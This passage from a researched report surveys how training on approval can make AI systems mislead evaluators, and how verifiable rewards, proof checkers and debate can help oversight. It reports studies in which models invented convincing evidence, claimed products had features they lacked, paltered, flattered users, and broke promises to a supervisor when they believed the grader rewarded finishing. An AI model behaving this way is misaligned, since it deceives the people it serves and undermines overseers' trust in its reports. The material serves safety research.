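The false acceptance rate rose by about 24 points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes half of the answers and 35% of the programs were correct. It also combines error rates for all outputs with false acceptance rates for problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Still, d′ fell enough to suggest that the evaluators became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just more lenient. With the task-specific reward, they seem to have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

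Less effort does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the reward, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

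In another experiment on 160 of the problems, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. This time correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. The problem was therefore a reward that wrong answers could earn, not training itself.

### Missing stories and a reward model that could not check

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code behind this experiment. They had meant to build on it, but in their own runs the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. The published model was strongly biased toward B even before RLHF.

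One reason was that the code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens during training, so the model being trained could do little better than guess on most questions. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge of this because it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

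The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. This made it easy for the model to improve its arguments and nearly impossible to improve its correctness.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model explain its reasoning before it answered. The reward model's prompt included the story and marked which quotations in an argument came from it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, though the training curves in their appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%. By either set of figures, training on preferences made the model more accurate once it could find the right answer and the reward model could check it.

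They conclude that the missing text caused all of the original problem in this setting, but one of their tests casts doubt on that. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The new model or the new way of answering must therefore have made some difference. Their definition of the problem also requires accuracy to fall, which makes it narrower than Wen and colleagues' central claim that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

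More importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the retrained model's remaining wrong answers, about 28% of the total, were more convincing than its earlier ones. If evaluators had accepted 65% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones before training, and 74% and 70% afterwards, roughly as in the original experiment with the general reward, they would have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But because the model was much more accurate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong would still have fallen from 43% to 27%.

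Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain the programming model or test the task-specific reward. They found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most of the problems were complete, so this flaw is less serious than the missing stories.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation, because people short of time can't check a long source for every answer. They added that the judges in earlier experiments with these stories did not have the full text. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help and that the paper doesn't mention these limits. The paper's appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model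 received part of it, so a reader could hardly have known from the list that the reward models did not receive the story.

The reply has some merit, because raters often judge summaries of documents they haven't read or reports on experiments they didn't see. But a developer would not normally hide the source from the model as well, and the paper presented its setup as standard practice.

The human measurements remain valid because evaluators did accept more of the wrong answers. They show that optimizing for approval can make errors more convincing when neither the model nor the reward model has what it needs to get the answer right. They are not a good estimate of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The criticism affects the programming result less, but the reward there came from a weak set of tests rather than human preferences.

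### Assistants trained to satisfy shoppers

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Only the assistant could see the products' features, and the honest answer was sometimes unwelcome. The customer rated the conversation before finding out whether the product was suitable.

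A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers who provided the training ratings. As training went on, their satisfaction rose while the value of what they bought fell.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what these assistants said, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. The table shows how often the Llama 3 8B assistant claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted.

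| What the assistant's records showed | Claimed to have the feature, before training | Claimed to have the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test. The records supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training but only 39% afterwards, so a customer could learn much less from being told "yes".

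To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues defined a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between how likely the model considers a statement to be true and whether it asserts the statement. An index near 1 means the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. An index near 0 can mean either that the model reports its beliefs honestly or that it consistently says the opposite. Training raised the index by about 0.29. This suggests that the assistant had not just become confused about the products. But the researchers inferred its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, which may not capture everything it could work out from the records.

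They also had an AI judge count four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. All four became more common, by 27% to 58% in the shopping test but only by about 4% to 10% in tests on other subjects. Paltering also became the most harmful of the four to customers' purchases. It is hard to catch because each statement a customer checks will be true.

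These labels are less reliable than the count of false claims. People who applied them agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time, but matching the majority is weaker evidence when people disagree this much. The models were also small, and they had been trained to satisfy customers in a setting designed so that honesty would often disappoint those customers. A commercial developer would normally reward accuracy as well.

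Liang and colleagues tested two trained assistants on 200 real people. One had learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers call the second method hindsight simulation.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
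| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People's first impressions hardly distinguished the two assistants, so a developer relying on those impressions would have had no reason to choose the better one. The study shows that the timing of the ratings made a large difference, but it can't show how much harm the immediate ratings did because it did not include the assistant as it was before training.

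### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

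OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user feedback, which it later called the wrong decision. None of its tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that preference training was the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI has not published a test of the new reward alone, and it did not report whether the update gave more wrong answers. A sycophantic answer may contain no factual errors, and someone who disliked the flattery could have noticed it without checking any facts.

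A user may click thumbs-up because an answer was pleasant, while a paid rater usually has instructions to judge its accuracy. The GPT-4o episode therefore doesn't show that every form of RLHF has this effect.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

The experiments so far don't show whether models learn separate tricks, such as writing at length, or a more general habit of working out what will score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the general habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The scores came from automated graders, not people.

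A model optimising for a high score and one optimising for helpfulness behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models responded to them.

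The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues make many of their comparisons in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because percentages have little room to change near 0% or 100%. On this scale, the gap between the two columns grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before training on any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate shown in the table. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

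A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, did too. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. But the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

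This is only one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also depends on the model believing the invented documents. Fine-tuning on them might have had other effects, but those effects would not easily explain why the late version responded so much more strongly than the early one.

The result matters for preference training because a model with this general habit would not need to learn each cue separately. If a developer stopped the reward model from favoring long answers, the model could look for another feature that the grader rewards. The habit does not harm correctness while the grader reliably rewards correct answers, but it becomes a problem when the grader can't tell whether an answer is correct, or when the model predicts that nobody is checking. Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether the habit made wrong answers more convincing to people. Their graders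 were automatic, so replacing human raters with automatic scoring does not by itself prevent the habit.

### Changing the raters, the reward or the training

Developers can try to make any of the argument's premises false. For example, they can make votes depend less on cues by using experts or giving raters more information. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that had not shown up in ordinary users' ratings, although the testers did not identify it clearly. Hindsight ratings helped the shopping assistant because raters no longer had to rely on what it told them.

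However, careful raters are not enough if the reward model lacks the information they used. Wen and colleagues trained a task-specific reward model on judgments from people who had no time limit, yet the false acceptance rate rose as much as it did with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The task-specific model learned from the raters' verdicts but didn't have the story they had read, which it needed to reach such verdicts itself. Experts also have their own preferences, and the PhD-level annotators of ResearchQA strongly preferred longer answers.

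Another approach is to remove known cues from the reward. Correcting for one large cue can be enough to make correctness add more to the reward than polish does. In the invented example, suppose that 0.9 of the 1.5 points for polish came from length and 0.6 from an assertive tone. If the developer subtracts the points for length, a polished wrong answer scores 0.6 and a plain right one scores 1.0. The wrong answer then wins 40% of the time, even though its tone still helps it.

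But like Chatbot Arena's style control, length correction can go too far, and it can then train the model to leave out useful steps. This kind of correction also works only for cues someone has thought to measure. The points an argument gains by citing convincing but invented evidence are hard to subtract.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimize. They commonly penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which makes mistakes in the reward model harder to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results suggest stopping before true quality begins to fall. To know when to stop, a developer needs a better measure of quality than the reward model, at least for a sample of answers.

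The remaining approach is to make correct answers easier to produce and reward. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by more than 20 points when the model and its grader had the full story. Developers can also use a verifiable reward where one exists, but the check has to be thorough. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass two easy tests, and its wrong programs became harder for people to catch.

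## Tasks whose answers can be checked without trusting the text

A developer can use a verifiable reward only for work that can be checked mechanically. *Checkability* is the extent to which an evaluator can tell whether work is correct without relying on how it reads. It depends on how much of the work's correctness the check covers, how often the check is wrong and what resources it requires. The table lists tasks from most to least checkable.

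| Task | What the check is | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the theorem is the one people wanted |
| Code with tests | A test suite | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Fact with a source | Reading the source | Whether the source is right |
| Forecast | Waiting for the outcome | How much of the result was luck |
| Open-ended research and advice | Partial checks, or later results | Most of it |

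Forecasts can be checked very reliably against what happens, but only later, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a prediction was good. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it fails to happen. It takes about 100 yes-or-no questions to clearly distinguish a forecaster who gets 70% right from a weaker one expected to get 60% right.

Tasks can also move up the table as their answers become easier to check. Translating a proof into a form that software can check used to take years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the effort for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, at about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

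### How a verifiable reward works

In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer compares each mark with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones. If all eight attempts get the same mark, the model learns nothing from that problem.

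RLHF depends on what raters like, but on tasks with checkable answers, a wrong answer scores 0 however polished it is, so the model can't raise its score by polishing the text.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used rewards of this kind to train a model called R1-Zero, mainly on mathematics and code. Its single-attempt accuracy on problems from a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company avoided learned reward models here because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit them. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. Because the reward did not depend on raters' taste, it gave the model no incentive to write clearly. When training the final R1, DeepSeek went back to reward models for general conversation, which can't be checked mechanically.

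### What Lean guarantees

Mathematics has the strongest checks. Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, works roughly like this:

1. A person or a model writes the statement of a theorem in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or a model writes a proof.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the permitted axioms and results it has already checked.

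Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive it is. The failed First Proof attempt from February cited a "standard" result that was false. A Lean version would have needed a proof of that result, which does not exist.

In October 2026, proofs that a computer can check settled a long-open question about the problem 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and must determine whether any setting of the switches meets them all. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding faster algorithms, and both companies published proofs in Lean. Anthropic (2026) labels its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm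 for 3-SAT*, as mainly AI-generated text of which humans understand "some parts".

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out. Leaving out less important factors, the two bounds are:

paper: 2^O(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

Lean: 2^O(n × (log log n)² ÷ √(log n))

O(…) means "at most a constant times the expression in parentheses". In both bounds, the quantity multiplying n approaches zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any positive c, however small. Either bound therefore refutes the hypothesis.

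Researchers have also written simpler proofs. Two appeared within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. These proofs are useful to people who want to know why the hypothesis is false, because a Lean certificate does not explain that.

### Errors in the checker

This guarantee depends on the kernel being correct. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug. The nanoda bug already had a fix, and Lean's developers fixed theirs an hour after receiving a report.

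A second, independent proof checker helps, though it can fail along with the first. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that such checkers are worth having and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

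*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs that Claude models wrote under close human supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it to recheck an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless it was asked to.

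### Whether the theorem is the one announced

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. Setting a, b and c to zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof and the result will look stronger than it is.

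OpenAI's October release of more than 700 mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Xena stresses that OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

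The label can therefore become a cue like any other. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof that extends his own work. Before he had had time to digest the proof, he presumed that it was correct, partly because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". His presumption was reasonable, but it relied on a report that the proof had been checked.

An expert can often compare a statement with a paper quickly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read OpenAI's formal statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound. He also worked out that the algorithm that achieves the paper's bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Readers had not learned this from the kernel or the paper. No computer could store an input that large, so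 the theorem changes what is known about 3-SAT but does not speed up any real calculation.

Other statements take much longer to read. In one AI-generated library, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right, because a mistake in one of the catalogue's entries would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made a theorem too weak.

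A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean proof can't establish that the accompanying text is correct, because the AI may have changed the argument while translating it. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. That result concerns all possible texts, so an expert can still check one particular statement. If the statement is right, the theorem holds even when the written argument contains an error, though the error still matters to anyone who learns the method from the text.

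### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues said on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that they were concentrating on whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

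The definitions needed work. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak, because it did not prove that the constructed object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Lean had correctly accepted the weaker theorem, and it took people who knew the physics to see that it fell short of the announcement.

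The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. No proof checker can detect this, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on who had the idea. Credit still affects careers and helps readers find the ideas in their original form.

The committee withheld OpenAI's material while it did this work, and that decision was controversial. Its members still favor a short delay before release, so that each proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that the physics community should set any such policy, and they released the remaining material marked as unassessed.

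### How long errors last in informal proofs

Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the argument. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes spending many hours on an early manuscript as a student. He checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusted their authors and others who had read them.

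In First Proof, OpenAI posted an attempt at problem 2 and announced six days later that the proof was probably wrong. Conditions were unusually favorable for finding errors, because many mathematicians were looking at only ten problems and the organisers had published their own solutions. OpenAI's much larger October release attracted less attention per paper. By 12 November, about five weeks after that release, Xena had reported that three papers, all without Lean code, had been retracted because of a sign error.

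Errors in human proofs can go unnoticed for longer. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) mentions László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, in which Harald Helfgott found a serious error after 14 months. All these figures are elapsed times, which depend on how many people are checking. They don't show how many hours an expert needs, or whether AI proofs take longer to check than human ones of equal difficulty.

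AI proofs can also be correct but seem implausible. The first version of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was "completely unreadable", according to a Science report quoted by Novaknown, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. A referee might well have rejected that first version. A formal proof gives readers a reason to keep working through an argument they would otherwise have abandoned.

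### Code that passes its tests

A test suite checks only the cases that somebody thought to include. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR published a small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR reviewed a sample by hand, none of it was ready to add to the project. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that was hard to maintain. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken.

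For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review code from several 2024 and 2025 models. All the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some human-written code.

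Some of the rejected code broke other parts of the project or failed to solve the problem, but some worked and was just badly written. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to respond to comments. Newer models may do better on both counts.

Gaps in the tests do more damage when the tests also determine the reward. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hard problems and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones earn rewards, so 31% of the rewards go to wrong programs. Wen and colleagues' model, which had to pass only two easy tests, is an extreme case.

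### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even a perfect check can encourage plausible errors if it gives the same mark to a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models do this. If a model has a chance p of guessing correctly, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero.

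They trace the errors themselves to a model's initial training on text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has rarely seen. They would expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know a birthday, but right-or-wrong scoring discourages that.

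Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% sure does better to say that it doesn't know.

OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The last column applies a threshold of 50%, so each wrong answer loses one point.

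| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini looks slightly better if only right answers are counted, but it was wrong almost three times as often. First Proof's third batch used a similar penalty.

A penalty works only if the model can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured suggest that models often can. Changing the tests won't remove every incentive to guess, because arena voters also mark down tentative answers.

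### Whether the gains carry over

Verifiable rewards would help much more if training a model on mathematics and code also made it more reliable at giving advice or planning research. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not show similar gains elsewhere.

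Whether gains carried over to other tasks seemed to depend on the training method. When the researchers trained copies of one model only on mathematics, reinforcement learning with checked answers also improved performance on other tasks, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse. This is the best evidence that gains can carry over, but most of the other tasks, such as following exact formatting instructions, also had answers that software could check.

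However, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, gave false information 33% of the time on a test of facts about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. It also answered more of the questions correctly. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more right ones and more wrong ones. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show whether verifiable rewards caused the change. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with versions of o3 suggest that unwelcome behavior can also carry over from training, since the model increasingly did whatever it believed the grader wanted.

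The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. GPT-5.2 did well at criticising scientific papers, but some of the strongest AI agents were near chance at choosing between research proposals. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. None of these studies compared a model with and without training on verifiable rewards, so they don't show whether that training explains the results.

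A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with verifiable rewards, and compare their research plans or advice. Evaluators who only read the plans might reward better writing. Carrying out each plan to see how it turned out, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, could take about 100 hours of work.

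## Helping people judge work they cannot check alone

Much research and advice cannot be checked mechanically, and its results take too long to arrive, so someone has to judge the work itself. Scalable oversight is meant to help that person judge work that is too hard to judge unaided. The argument that we need it has four steps.

1. To supervise an AI system, people must be able to tell its correct work from its incorrect work at least somewhat better than chance.
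2. People's unaided discrimination falls as the work gets harder for them.
3. Beyond some level of difficulty, unaided people therefore cannot supervise.
4. Supervision beyond that level requires an aid that supplies the missing discrimination.

The common claim that people cannot supervise systems more capable than themselves assumes that no such aid exists.

The first step doesn't require a very accurate judge. Training averages over many verdicts, so a judge who prefers the right answer 55% of the time still pushes a model in the right direction, as long as the errors are random and not caused by a cue that the model can learn. Training can push the model in the wrong direction when wrong answers convince the judge more often than right ones, which seems to have happened with one of the three rewards in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The second step applies only to work that is hard to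 check, and a capable system's work doesn't have to be. A very capable model can produce a formal proof that a program checks, so that a person only has to understand what the theorem says.

Researchers have proposed several aids, and each leaves a different task to the person.

| Aid | What AI systems contribute | What the person must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for different answers | Tell which side has the better case |
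| Critique | A model points out possible errors | Confirm or dismiss a specific objection |
| Training for legibility | A model learns to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow | Check a clearly written solution |
| Prover-estimator debate | One model splits a claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is | Judge one small claim |

### When checking is easier than producing

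These aids all assume that some kind of checking takes less skill than producing the work. For example, most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but a schoolchild could check a mathematician's answer of 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

Research proposals can be harder to check than to write. A model can write one in minutes, but finding out whether the idea works means running the experiments. Claims that something is absent can also be hard to check. The claim that 8,051 is prime means that no whole number from 2 to 89 divides it, and a person checking by division would have to rule out all of them. The claim that a program has no security flaws is similar, but with far more possibilities to rule out.

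But a single counterexample refutes such a claim, and it may be easy to check even if it was hard to find. Anyone told that 83 divides 8,051 can confirm it. In debate and critique, an AI system searches for counterexamples and a person checks them.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way of training models that works like this:

1. Two models argue for different answers to the same question.
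2. They take turns making short statements and can attack each other's claims.
3. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both models.

The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. The person judging also doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation, the opponent disputes a step that relies on a third-party library, and they end up disagreeing over which version of the library the live system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

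Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check quickly. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger. An example is whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A full proof may have to cover every possible reply, but a debate follows a single line of play in which each side chooses its own best moves. However, perfect play may take far more computing power than any real model has, and the result assumes the judge makes no mistakes.

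In the first experiment, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. The experiment involved no people and no arguments in words.

Later experiments gave mixed results, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time. Judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters or the adviser could see, and they did better with debate. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting. Optimizing debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate,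 but stronger advisers with no opponent made them less accurate, because the judges agreed with these advisers more often whether or not they were right.

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges on a much wider range of tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge directly. If only the debaters can see a text, they can show the judge relevant passages. But if the judge already has all the facts and lacks the skill to interpret them, the debaters can offer only arguments. People who supervise more capable systems will often lack that skill, so success with hidden texts is weaker evidence for debate than it seems.

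### Newer trials with people

Two more recent trials differ on this point. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argued for and against each claim using sources the researchers gave them, and the judges could question both. In Carro and colleagues' trial, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. They had no special access to the answers, only more knowledge and skill than the judges.

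| Trial | Aid | Judges' accuracy before | Judges' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' trial, much of debate's advantage came from helping judges who started out right keep their answers. When an adviser argued for the wrong answer, these judges gave up the right one about half the time. Among people with mainstream views, such switches happened in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved by seven points in debates, as much as everyone else, but they also improved in consultancy, so debate's advantage for them was not statistically significant.

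The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' trial looks larger, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. A judge who merely dropped that belief and guessed would also have improved, which could account for more than half of the gain. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

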